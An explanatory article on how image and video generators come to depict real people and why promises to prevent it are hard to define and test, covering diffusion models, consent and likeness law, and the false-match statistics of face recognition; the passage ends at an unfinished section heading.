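# Can image and video generators reliably avoid depicting real, identifiable people?

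## How a generator comes to show a real person

Image and video generators are programs that turn a prompt (a written request), a supplied picture or both into new pictures or clips. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the company's image tools produce more than 3 billion pictures a week. Some of those pictures show real people. A depiction is a likeness of a real person if viewers can recognise that person in it, whatever its style and however the system produced it. Some makers promise that their generators will produce no likenesses, or will produce them only with the consent of the person shown. Readers need to know how a generator makes a picture to judge such a promise, because a real face can enter at several points, and a safeguard at one point may have no effect at the others.

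### From noise to a picture

The usual design is the diffusion model. Its training consists of a single exercise, which the developers' software repeats over a huge collection of pictures. The software takes a clean picture, mixes random noise into it, and has a neural network estimate the noise that went in. In the form that Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give, the mixture is

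noised picture = √a × clean picture + √(1 − a) × noise

where a runs from 1 (a clean picture) down to 0 (pure noise). At a = 0.25, for instance, the clean picture keeps a weight of 0.5 and the noise gets about 0.87. Training then adjusts the network so as to shrink the squared difference between the estimated noise and the real noise.

To generate a picture, the system starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the system removes part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats on the slightly cleaner result. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran two recent models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, with 28 such steps. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that coarse structure forms before fine detail. The outline of a head therefore presumably settles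 before the features that identify a particular person. Different starting noise gives a different picture, according to *Performance Plateaus in Inference-Time Scaling for Text-to-Image Diffusion Without External Models* (2025). One harmless result is therefore weak evidence about what the same prompt will produce next time.

Most systems do this work on a compressed version of the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method. An encoder shrinks each training picture to a small grid of numbers, diffusion takes place on such grids, and a decoder turns the final grid into pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side eightfold, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid. Ordinary face-recognition software needs pixels, so it can be used only after the decoder has run.

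### How words steer the picture

A text encoder, a separate neural network, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. The denoising network receives these lists at every step. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, they enter through cross-attention, computed as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Each place in the picture supplies a query (a row of Q), and each token supplies a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The better a query fits a key, the more weight that token has at that place. The softmax makes the weights at each place add up to 1, and d, the length of the queries and keys, sets the scale.

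Suppose a face is forming in one patch of a picture, and the prompt contains a person's name and the words "smiling" and "park". The patch's weights for these might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so it receives a blend of their three values in those proportions. *Divide-and-Denoise* (2026) describes how researchers turn such weights into maps showing where in the picture each token had its effect.

A generator learns to link a name to a face from captions. Developers train the network on captioned pictures, and it receives each caption as an additional input while it estimates the noise, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. If many captions pair the same name with the same face, the name makes the estimate more accurate, and training strengthens the association. This is called identity memorisation, a model's learned ability to produce a specific real person's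 face.

Newer systems use different architectures. FLUX.1 and Z-Image have no separate cross-attention step. They put text tokens and picture tokens into one sequence, in which every token can attend to every other. Infinity-2B, the third model that Li and colleagues studied, is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the picture piece by piece, in this case over 13 scales from coarse to fine. A system can also combine approaches. When OpenAI presented its 4o image generator in March 2025, one sample picture showed a whiteboard with a diagram running from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels. These differences matter for safeguards because a technique that edits cross-attention layers can't be applied to a model without them.

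### Weights, fine-tuning and video

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The version of Stable Diffusion that Nasr and colleagues examined had 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million images. Fewer than six weights per image is too few to store a photograph, so the model has to keep mostly what recurs across its images, such as a face that appears in thousands of them.

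Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller dataset, such as a firm's product photographs or one person's portraits. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular form that needs less computing power, leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file, called an adapter, that people can share separately. With or without an adapter, fine-tuning can teach a model a face that was not in its original training data.

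Video generators apply the same denoising to a whole sequence of frames. Attention links positions across frames as well as within each one, which helps keep a face consistent throughout a clip. Many of these systems can also animate a photograph. *Anti-Prompt* (2026) compares two ways of feeding the photograph into the model. In CogVideoX, video, photograph and text tokens all attend to one another. In LTX-Video, text enters through cross-attention, while the photograph acts through a purely visual pathway. A face in the photograph can therefore appear in the clip even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

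### Copies, new likenesses and invented faces

A generator can depict a real person by nearly copying a training photograph, or by drawing the person in a pose, lighting and setting that no training photograph shows. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) traces how these two behaviours arise. With little training data, a diffusion model can only reproduce its training examples. As the data grow, it starts to produce blends that match none of them, and later it generates freely. Copying and novelty coexist for part of this transition. Pham measured this mainly on standard datasets of digits, clothing, small objects and churches, so the work explains a mechanism but does not measure how often either behaviour occurs with faces.

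Safeguards against copying training photographs still allow many depictions of real people. Nasr and colleagues observed that Stable Diffusion could draw an entirely recognisable Barack Obama that was not close to any training photograph. A filter that checks only for copied photographs would not block that picture.

When a model has not learned a name, it usually invents a plausible face, which is called identity fabrication. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "Jodie Foster", whose face the models reproduce, with the made-up name "Jolie Fuster", for which they generate a face from whatever the name suggests about age, sex or origin. The two results look equally convincing to someone who has never seen the person named.

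### Comparing faces by numbers

Checking at scale whether generated faces resemble real people requires a way to measure similarity. Developers train face-recognition software to turn each face image into a list of numbers, called a face embedding, so that images of the same person give similar lists. The common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors. It equals the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

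Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two photographs of one woman give A = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a photograph of a stranger gives C = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each list has length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. The similarity of A and B is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, and that of A and C is 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36. With a match threshold of 0.5, the software would classify A and B as the same person and A and C as different people. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. Alper and colleagues used this kind of score to compare generated faces with real photographs.

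### Four routes to a real face

The simplest way to generate a real person's face is to name the person in the prompt. If a user types "Idris Elba waiting for a bus", a model that has learned Elba's face will draw it. This mostly affects famous people, since a private person's name will normally produce a made-up face. Across four models, Alper and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.53 between the traffic to a person's Wikipedia page and the resemblance of the generated face to that person. These correlations leave most of the variation unexplained, so a developer cannot tell from fame alone whether a model has learned a given person's face, such as that of a little-known actor or local politician.

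A prompt can produce a real person's likeness without naming them. For example, a user might ask for "the president of France giving a speech", and the captions in the training data link that office to very few faces. The text encoder passes on the context of the whole prompt, and *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) makes the general point that generation is sensitive to context as well as to single tokens. A likeness can appear even when the user doesn't intend one. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), an early version of that generator occasionally drew public figures whom nobody had requested by name. Prompts that describe a person without naming them mainly expose famous people with a well-known office, role or costume. A little-known person is at risk only if the model has learned both their face and a distinctive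 detail that a prompt can use to evoke it, and a private person is hardly at risk at all.

When the user supplies a reference photograph to guide the result, a generator can depict a real person whether or not they are famous. Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*, gave ChatGPT a selfie and asked it to add a bear. It mangled the lettering on his shirt, but the person was "very clearly me". When OpenAI launched Images 2.5 in September 2026, it promoted a viral prompt that shows users how they would have looked in the 1980s, and it advertised more recognisable subjects as an improvement. The feature works equally well on a photograph of a neighbour or a former partner. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI required users of Sora 2, its video generator, to attest that they had the consent of the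 people in uploaded images. Famous people are also exposed. Dupré (2026), in *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, traced one supposed picture of the singer Miley Cyrus to a real photograph of the actress Lena Dunham with the face replaced.

Lesser-known people who work in front of a camera have complained repeatedly this year. OECD's *AI-Generated Model Image Sparks Portrait Rights Controversy in Taiwan* (2026) records that the fashion brand Life8 apologised for AI-generated advertisements that closely resembled a male model, down to his tattoos and the shape of his eyes. In The Daily Dot's *This is insane*, another model points to matching freckles and a bump on the nose. Neither account establishes how the pictures were made. So many matching details make it more likely that someone gave the generator a photograph of the model than that the resemblance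 was accidental, but they do not prove it. The tattoos also show a limit of face embeddings, because viewers may recognise someone by features outside the face.

Last, a generated face can resemble a real person by chance, even though the model did not learn that person's face and nobody asked for it. For example, a designer might request "a friendly pharmacist" for a leaflet and get a face that looks like a pharmacist two towns away, who then gets calls about it. This can happen to anyone, but private people have the least warning because no maker has their names on a list or their faces on file. Even very rare coincidences add up at current volumes. If one picture in a million resembled a bystander closely enough to cause trouble, 3 billion pictures a week would include 3,000 such cases.

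There is little evidence on accidental resemblance. In *AI generated character(s) accidentally resembling real life people*, a post on Adobe's user forum, enricob20365327 (2025) asked about the legal risk, and the only person who replied mentioned having had the experience. In *What if real people recognize themselves in your photo*, Elena, writing for a seller of generated faces, says there is a "0% chance" that the company produced a complainant's face, because its training pictures all came from in-house shoots with professional models. That is a good reason to think the system did not learn the complainant's face, but it does not rule out a likeness, which depends on what viewers recognise. It also does not protect the professional models whose faces the system did learn.

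### Who is asking, and where the model runs

How well a safeguard works depends on the user. A casual user makes ordinary requests and gives up when the system refuses, while a determined user looks for ways around the safeguards. Simply trying many times greatly improves the chance of success. If a filter misses one forbidden request in a hundred, and the misses are independent, someone who makes a hundred such requests has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

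Published figures often describe only one of these users. In the early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI looked at more than 100,000 requests and found public figures in fewer than 2.6 per cent of the images, but that rate reflects ordinary use by a small invited group. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI instead wrote prompts to provoke forbidden pictures, and it warns that the resulting rates do not represent everyday traffic. A fixed set of hard prompts also does not reproduce the behaviour of a person who adapts after each refusal.

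The other condition is where the model runs. A hosted service runs on the maker's computers, so the maker can check the prompt, any reference photograph and the finished picture, and can close the accounts of people who keep trying to depict real people. With open weights, the maker publishes the model for download. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) released a successor to Stable Diffusion this way, to support open research and transparency. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the maker's filters and fine-tune it on new faces. The only safeguards left in the downloaded file are those the maker built in through the training data or the weights, and the user can alter the weights. Assessing a safeguard therefore means finding out which routes to a real face it closes, and against whom.

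## Deciding what is promised, about whom and against whom

A company that promises "no real people" could mean that its generator refuses to draw celebrities, or that no face it produces will resemble anyone alive. Engineers can make a generator refuse nearly all requests that name a celebrity, but they cannot rule out every resemblance. People who build or judge a safeguard need to define the promise before they measure anything, because the same picture can violate one version of it and be acceptable under another.

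### Five promises

The narrowest promise is that a generator will not depict any public figure on a list when a prompt names them. The promise is broken if a prompt names a listed person and viewers recognise that person in the resulting picture. The maker is well placed to find breaches because it has the list and the prompts, and public figures have plenty of photographs for comparison. Drawing up the list is the hard part, because models also learn some faces that are not famous. The promise also doesn't cover prompts that describe a public figure without naming them.

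A broader promise is that users will not get a recognisable picture of any particular person they ask for, whether by name, description or reference photograph. A generator breaks this promise only if the user was aiming at a real person and viewers recognise that person in the result. If the user uploads a photograph, software can compare the face in it with the face in the output without the maker knowing whose face it is. If the user describes a former colleague in words, only the user and people who know the colleague could tell whether the output shows that person.

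Some makers allow depictions of real people who have consented. Image analysis cannot determine whether such a picture is allowed, because two identical pictures can differ in whether the person consented. The maker has to keep a record of who agreed to what. The person depicted knows best whether they agreed, but may never see the picture. Consent is also limited to particular uses, so someone who lets a friend put them in a birthday video has not agreed to appear in an advertisement for loans.

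A maker can also promise to allow depictions of real people but block harmful ones. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* quotes a joint statement, representing 61 authorities worldwide, that lists intimate imagery without consent, defamatory depictions and other harmful content featuring real people. Software can detect nudity without identifying the person, so a maker that blocks all realistic nudity protects even people who aren't on any list from that harm. Defamation is much harder to detect because it can depend on a caption added later. A picture of a mayor accepting an envelope may be a cartoonist's joke or forged evidence, and the mayor will probably learn how it was used before the maker does.

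The broadest promise is that no generated face will resemble anyone alive. Any face that an observer could take for a particular living person breaks this promise, whatever the prompt or training data. Nobody has photographs of everyone alive, so neither the maker nor an auditor can search for breaches systematically. Breaches come to light when someone who knows the person happens to see the picture. At billions of pictures a week, the only safe way to keep this promise is to produce no realistic faces.

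These promises are hard to rank by strength. A ban on harmful depictions protects a schoolteacher who is on no list of public figures, but it allows a picture of a film star waiting for a bus. A rule requiring consent would block that picture, and would also block a caricature of a prime minister unless the generator's maker adds an exception.

### How OpenAI and Adobe word their rules

OpenAI has changed its position on public figures more than once. In 2023 it set DALL·E 3 to decline requests for them by name, but by July 2025 it had reversed that default. In *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, OpenAI acknowledges that its 4o image generator can often draw a public figure from a text prompt, and it offers public figures a form for asking not to appear. It also forbids users to edit pictures of any real individual "without their explicit consent", or to create pictures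 to impersonate, harass or otherwise harm the person depicted.

That page therefore mixes three standards: consent for edits, absence of harm for new pictures, and a right to object for public figures. Much of it also consists of rules for users, worded as "You may not", which do not commit OpenAI to building a system that refuses. A tester who obtains a forbidden picture has found a gap in the filters but has not shown that OpenAI broke a promise.

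OpenAI adopted a stricter policy for Sora 2 in September 2025, promising to block depictions of public figures who had not opted in. It also requires users to attest that people in uploaded images have consented. This gives the company a record and may deter casual users, but it doesn't prove consent because users can lie.

Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, last updated in June 2026, bars contributors to Adobe Stock, a marketplace for licensed pictures, from putting the names of known real people in prompts for generative AI, or in titles and keywords. Adobe can read the titles and keywords, but it may never see the prompt, which the contributor could have typed into another company's generator, so it presumably has to take the contributor's word. Because the rule covers words rather than faces, it sometimes catches the wrong pictures. A contributor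 breaks it by typing a singer's name even if the generator produces an invented face, but not by getting the singer's face without naming her, although other Adobe rules may still exclude that picture. Adobe accepts some editorial photographs and illustrations that refer to real people, but it makes no such allowance for AI-generated work.

### Whom the law treats as identifiable

Most of these promises depend on someone recognising a person. Legislators have differed on who must recognise the person and how.

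The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's 2016 data protection law, gives the broadest answer. It covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, part of the explanatory preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the holder of the data or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out from others. Cost, time and available technology all affect which means are reasonably likely to be used. A face that no viewer would have recognised in 2016 may therefore become identifiable once face search is cheap. The GDPR may not cover chance resemblances at all, since a face that nobody modelled on a stranger arguably does not relate to that stranger.

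Section 3344 of California's Civil Code, the state's right-of-publicity statute, lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in advertising or on goods without their consent. A person is readily identifiable in a photograph if someone looking with the naked eye can reasonably determine that it shows the person who is complaining. Applying this test requires only a complainant and a picture, with no database or software. But the test is written for photographs, and the statute has no matching definition for "likeness", the word that better fits a generated face.

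The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, including computer-made ones, which it calls digital forgeries. It defines an identifiable individual as someone who appears in the image and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark, is visible. An image can therefore qualify without showing a face, and a safeguard that relies only on face embeddings would miss it. To count as a forgery, an image must also be one that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. The Act places duties on people who publish such images and on platforms, which must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it sets no standard for the generators.

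### The EU ban on intimate pictures without consent

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does set one. It amends Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The ban on nudification apps applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 had no such ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026.

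The ban covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent to that particular generation or manipulation. A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material. The new provisions do not restrict other likenesses of real people.

The amendments do not add a definition of "identifiable" to the Act. Lawyers will probably borrow the GDPR's definition, though that is an inference. Recital 12 explains that a "realistic" depiction must show the person's face, voice or body in a credible way, whether or not it fully matches their actual appearance. A maker would therefore be unwise to treat a low face-similarity score as a defence, because a picture with the wrong nose could still fall under the ban if viewers can tell who it is.

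A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce such material. With any other system, including a general-purpose generator, the provider breaks the ban only if two conditions both hold. The forbidden output must be a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. One forbidden image from such a system therefore does not prove a breach. Under the European Union's recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, but the recital gives no failure rate. Some summaries change the test. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), for example, has "reasonable, proportionate and effective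 safeguards", which is not the enacted wording.

Providers must take account of foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification. This covers a user who keeps rewording requests, but probably not one who retrains the model. The text does not settle the intermediate case of a user who downloads somebody else's ready-made adapter. Makers of open-weight models have no general exemption. When people report misuse, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, taking into account how it released the system.

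The ban is narrower for deployers, the Act's term for people or organisations using a system. They break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so accidental output does not count. The definition also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so making such a picture of a former partner at home is a matter for criminal law.

The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Until the final version appears, providers have to judge for themselves what "adequate" means, and they risk fines of up to €35 million, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification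 apps takes effect* (2026).

### A guarantee for blameless users

Copyright scholars have faced a similar problem, because anyone can make a generator copy a text by pasting it into the prompt. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, concludes that a maker should guarantee that users who do not induce copying will very rarely get a copy, rather than try to guarantee that its model never copies.

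To make "do not induce" precise, Cohen imagines a clean room in which the model is trained again on data that excludes one protected work and everything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, whichever work is excluded, the probability that they would use this model to produce something substantially similar to that work, or to any other protected work that was never in the data, is at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model has a probability of at most κ of copying any protected work.

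Cohen proves that one kind of training meets this definition. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single item can change the model's behaviour much, with a number ε setting the limit. If the dataset contains at most one item derived from each protected work, then, leaving aside a small extra term,

risk of copying ≤ (e^ε × N + 1) × β

where N is the number of protected works that the data draw on. With ε = 1 and N = 10,000, the multiplier is about 27,000. A user who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of copying then needs a β of about 4 in 100 million. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious person can achieve something between one in a million and one in a billion, but admits to having no good argument for it beyond the observation that people avoid copying every day.

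Part of this thought experiment carries over to likeness, with people in place of protected works and a clean-room model trained without any picture of a given person. If the real model and the clean-room model produce that person's face equally often, the resemblance is due to chance, whereas if the real model produces it much more often, the cause is identity memorisation. A single picture cannot separate the two explanations, but comparing how often each model produces the face would.

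The guarantee does not carry over to faces. Cohen's β has to cover resemblance to everything missing from the training data. For faces, that means nearly everyone alive, and a plausible new face may well look like one of them (how often depends on how strict the comparison is). Even an honest user who asks for realistic faces then has a large β, so the bound protects nobody. Being careful helps little, because a user cannot avoid the face of a stranger they have never seen in the way a novelist can avoid copying a book they know. A usable guarantee would have to name the people it covers.

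The data requirement also can't be met for famous faces, since it would allow only one photograph per person. Differential privacy weakens quickly as a person appears in more photographs. With k photographs, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). At ε = 1, ten photographs raise it from 2.7 to about 22,000.

More fundamentally, Cohen's guarantee and a promise about likeness protect different people. Cohen wants to spare innocent users from liability, so it makes sense for the protection to lapse when the user is at fault. A promise about likeness is meant to protect the person depicted. If a woman's former partner uploads her photograph, a guarantee that covers only blameless users does nothing for her, though she has the most to lose. The EU ban suits her situation better because it makes the provider plan for foreseeable misuse.

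Two of Cohen's practical points do apply to likeness. First, an earlier definition, near access-freeness, limited how far each single answer could depend on a protected work. Cohen shows that a model can meet this definition and still let a user reconstruct the entire training set by sending many prompts, so a promise about likeness should cover everything a user generates over time. Second, nobody can check whether a user is blameless, not even the user, so Cohen proposes that the provider pay whenever the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can examine. A maker of image generators could accept responsibility on the same terms for people whose faces recur in its data.

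### One advertisement, five verdicts

Suppose a Danish furniture shop asks a hosted service for "a woman in her thirties laughing on a sofa". The shop names nobody, uploads no photograph and uses the result in an advertisement. A dental nurse in Chile then gets messages from friends who think she is the woman in the advertisement.

| Promise | Verdict | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| No named public figures | Kept: she is not a public figure, and nobody typed a name | The maker, from the prompt |
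| No recognisable person on request | Kept: the shop was not asking for her | The maker, if it stored the prompt and any uploads |
| No person without consent | Broken if the promise covers every recognisable face; kept if it covers only people whom users ask for or upload | The nurse, who knows that she never agreed |
| No harmful depiction | Kept for a sofa; doubtful if the same picture advertises treatment for an embarrassing disease | The nurse and her friends, once they see how the shop used it |
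| No resemblance to anyone alive | Broken | Her friends, by luck |

The consent promise needs the most careful drafting. "We never show real people without their permission" sounds like a rule about requests and uploads, but taken literally it also covers a real person, such as a nurse, whose likeness appears when no one asked for it or uploaded a photo. A maker that means to cover only requests and uploads should say so.

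The laws would not help her much either. Neither the EU ban nor the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies, because the picture is not intimate. Under California's naked-eye test, her friends' messages would be good evidence that she is identifiable, assuming a court there could hear the case and would treat a generated picture like a photograph. But the statute requires knowing use, and the shop had never heard of her. Her case would be stronger if she wrote to the shop and it kept running the advertisement.

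She may also suspect that the model learned her face. Retraining it without her photographs would test that directly, but no maker would pay for that over one complaint. Searching the training data for her is cheaper. If her holiday pictures appear there hundreds of times, the shop's innocence does not excuse the maker. If the search finds nothing, the resemblance is more likely to be chance, though the search could have missed her. Even without knowing the cause, the maker can offer her a way to complain and a block on that face in future results.

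## Measuring whether a generated face belongs to a real person

If the dental nurse in Chile complains, an auditor can use face-recognition software to score how similar a photograph of her is to the face in the furniture advertisement. Current software is good at this kind of single comparison between two known pictures. Checking whether a generated face resembles anyone at all would take billions of comparisons, and a score that is convincing in the nurse's case would then be very weak evidence.

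### Setting a match threshold

Face recognition software can wrongly match pictures of two different people or fail to match two pictures of the same person. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from NIST, the US standards institute that runs large public tests of this software, explains how to measure both errors. Testers have the software score many pairs of photographs of different people. The false match rate is the share of these pairs that score at or above a threshold. To get a rate of 0.1 per cent from a million pairs, testers set the threshold at the thousandth highest score. They then score pairs of photographs of the same person, and the miss rate is the share that fall below the threshold.

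A threshold applies to one recogniser, and often to only one version of it. Some developers' scores run from 0 to 1 and others' from 300 to 10,000, and NIST warns that none of them is the probability of a match. Cosine similarities also need calibrating. In *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023) found that the widely used recogniser ArcFace had a false match rate of 0.1 per cent at a cosine of only 0.2125 on a standard set of photographs. A report that a generated face "scored 0.4" against a celebrity is uninformative unless the tester names the recogniser and its false match rate at that score.

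The right false match rate depends on the use. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Frontex, the European Union's border agency, recommends 0.1 per cent as the minimum for automated passport gates. A gate compares each traveller with one passport, so at that rate someone carrying a random stranger's passport would get through about once in a thousand attempts. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) cites Apple's figure of about one in a million for unlocking a phone by face, and the company's warning that the risk is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13.

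Good software can meet the stricter rate without missing many true matches. NIST's one-to-one test covers more than 350 algorithms. On photographs taken at borders, the algorithm in 112th place missed 1.08 per cent of true pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, Biometric Update reported in March 2026. Older software can be much worse. Grother found that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them, with scores that photographs of different people reach less than once in two million comparisons.

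These error rates come from photographs of real people, mostly facing the camera. Grother shows that very small images, such as 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high similarity scores between different people, and that both kinds of error increase as the head turns. Generators often produce cartoons, faces in profile and small faces in crowds. To judge such pictures, a tester has to measure the error rates again on similar ones.

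### From one comparison to a whole population

Suppose a recogniser compares one generated face with N people, none of whom had anything to do with it, and each comparison has a false match rate f. Then

expected number of chance matches = N × f

chance of at least one match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If a generated face is compared with 10,000 strangers at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, the expected number of false matches is 10, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99 per cent. A threshold that works at a passport gate would therefore match nearly every generated face to a stranger in a search of this size.

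| False match rate | 10,000 people | 12 million people | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 10 | 12,000 | 8 million |
| 0.003 per cent | 0.3 | 360 | 240,000 |
| One in a million | 0.01 | 12 | 8,000 |

Even at a rate of one in a million, a face would have about 8,000 chance matches among everyone alive. To expect fewer than one, the rate would have to be under one in 8 billion, and a threshold that strict would miss many real likenesses. It would also have to separate identical twins, who make up 0.7 per cent of people in the United States, 0.5 per cent in West Africa and 0.3 per cent in East Asia, according to Grother. Even the lowest of these rates would mean 24 million identical twins worldwide.

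Even much shorter lists produce many false matches if enough people or pictures are checked. NIST gives the example of a casino that compares 10,000 visitors a day with photographs of 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million, it should expect to flag five innocent visitors every day. If a generator's maker checked each generated face against 5,000 public figures at the same false match rate, one face in 200 would match someone by chance. That would be 5 million false matches a week if it checked a billion faces a week.

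A high score supports the nurse's complaint that the advertisement looks like her, but it is weak evidence that the model learned her face. Thousands of other people might score as high, and she was singled out because her friends saw the picture. The same score would be much stronger evidence if the auditor had picked her in advance, for instance because her photographs appear often in the training data. Testers create a similar problem when they generate 100 pictures for one name and keep the best score. With a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, they have almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one false match if the comparisons are independent.

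### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The formula for at least one match assumes that comparisons are independent. In practice, an ordinary-looking face may match dozens of people on a list while an unusual one matches nobody. The expected number of matches can still be right on average over many faces, but it is a poor prediction for any single face. Some search software is also designed in ways that don't fit the formula, such as adjusting each score according to the rest of the database or using an index to avoid comparing every face. NIST reports that with some of these programs the false alarm rate stays roughly flat as the database grows, so testers need to measure searches directly.

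The other assumption, that the false match rate is the same for everyone, is wrong, because the rate varies widely between demographic groups. For one algorithm, at a threshold meant to give an overall rate of 1 in 33,000, NIST reports rates of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. These rates come from comparing people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

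A small group can therefore suffer most of the errors. NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which women falsely match other women at a rate of 1 in 100,000, men falsely match other men at 1 in 10 million, and nobody matches across the sexes. A search for a woman who is not in the database should produce an average of 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2 false matches, compared with 80,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.008 for a man. The search for a woman should produce 25 times as many false matches even though women are only a fifth of the database.

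The figure of 8,000 lookalikes also depends on differences between demographic groups. NIST found that people from different groups falsely match perhaps 10 to 100 times less often than people from the same group. Suppose a tester measured the one-in-a-million false match rate within a group, and 200 million people share a generated face's apparent sex, age range and origin. Those people would produce 200 chance matches and the other 7.8 billion would produce between 78 and 780, for a total of roughly 280 to 980. The total could be far larger for a group with a high false match rate.

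NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to real anatomical similarity, which produces them even in pristine photographs. NIST counts such a match as an error because the two people are different. Under a promise not to generate real people's likenesses, however, the match may be a breach, because viewers may see the same similarity that the software measured.

Choosing a better recogniser helps. NIST (2019) found that the search algorithms with the most equal error rates across demographic groups were also among the most accurate. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches, which protects people in that group from false alarms but causes more likenesses to be missed in every group.

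### Phantom leakage

Researchers who generate faces to train recognisers want invented people, so that they don't need photographs of real ones. They worry that a generator will reproduce people from its training data, which they call identity leakage. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) made preventing it the first of seven requirements for synthetic face datasets. The usual test used one recogniser to find the closest real photograph to each synthetic face, then counted how many pairs scored above a threshold.

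A year later, Borsukiewicz and colleagues showed that this test is unreliable. They compared nine public datasets of synthetic faces, whose generators have known training data, with four collections of real photographs (CASIA-WebFace, CelebA, FFHQ and WebFace4M). They used five recognisers, both separately and as an ensemble that averages their scores. They set each recogniser's threshold at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, using pairs of different people from LFW, a standard test set.

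In all nine datasets, at least 99.9 per cent of the synthetic faces matched someone in CASIA-WebFace and someone in WebFace4M, even when the generator had never used those photographs. For example, the generator behind SynMulti-PIE was trained only on FFHQ, yet every one of its faces matched a person in CASIA-WebFace. The researchers call such results phantom leakage. Some people may appear in several of these collections, since researchers gathered them from the web, but that could hardly account for every match. Chance could, because CASIA-WebFace contains 10,572 people, and at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent a face should match about ten of them.

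The results also depended heavily on the choice of recogniser. When the synthetic dataset HyperFace was compared with CelebA, the share of faces above the threshold was 0.3 per cent with a recogniser called IResNet18, 57.4 per cent with TransFace, 97.4 per cent with EdgeFace and 8.8 per cent with the ensemble. HyperFace's generator did use CelebA, so these matches are not phantom leakage. But it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the dataset leaks hardly at all or almost completely, and a company could pick the recogniser that produced the result it wanted.

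The threshold is based on little data. LFW's standard protocol has 3,000 pairs of different people, so about three pairs determine the threshold for a false match rate of 0.1 per cent. A rate measured on LFW also does not apply to other photographs. CelebA has almost as many people as CASIA-WebFace, so multiplying that number by the rate again gives about ten chance matches per face, but IResNet18 found a match for fewer than 2 per cent of the faces in each of the nine datasets.

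### Scaled Overlap

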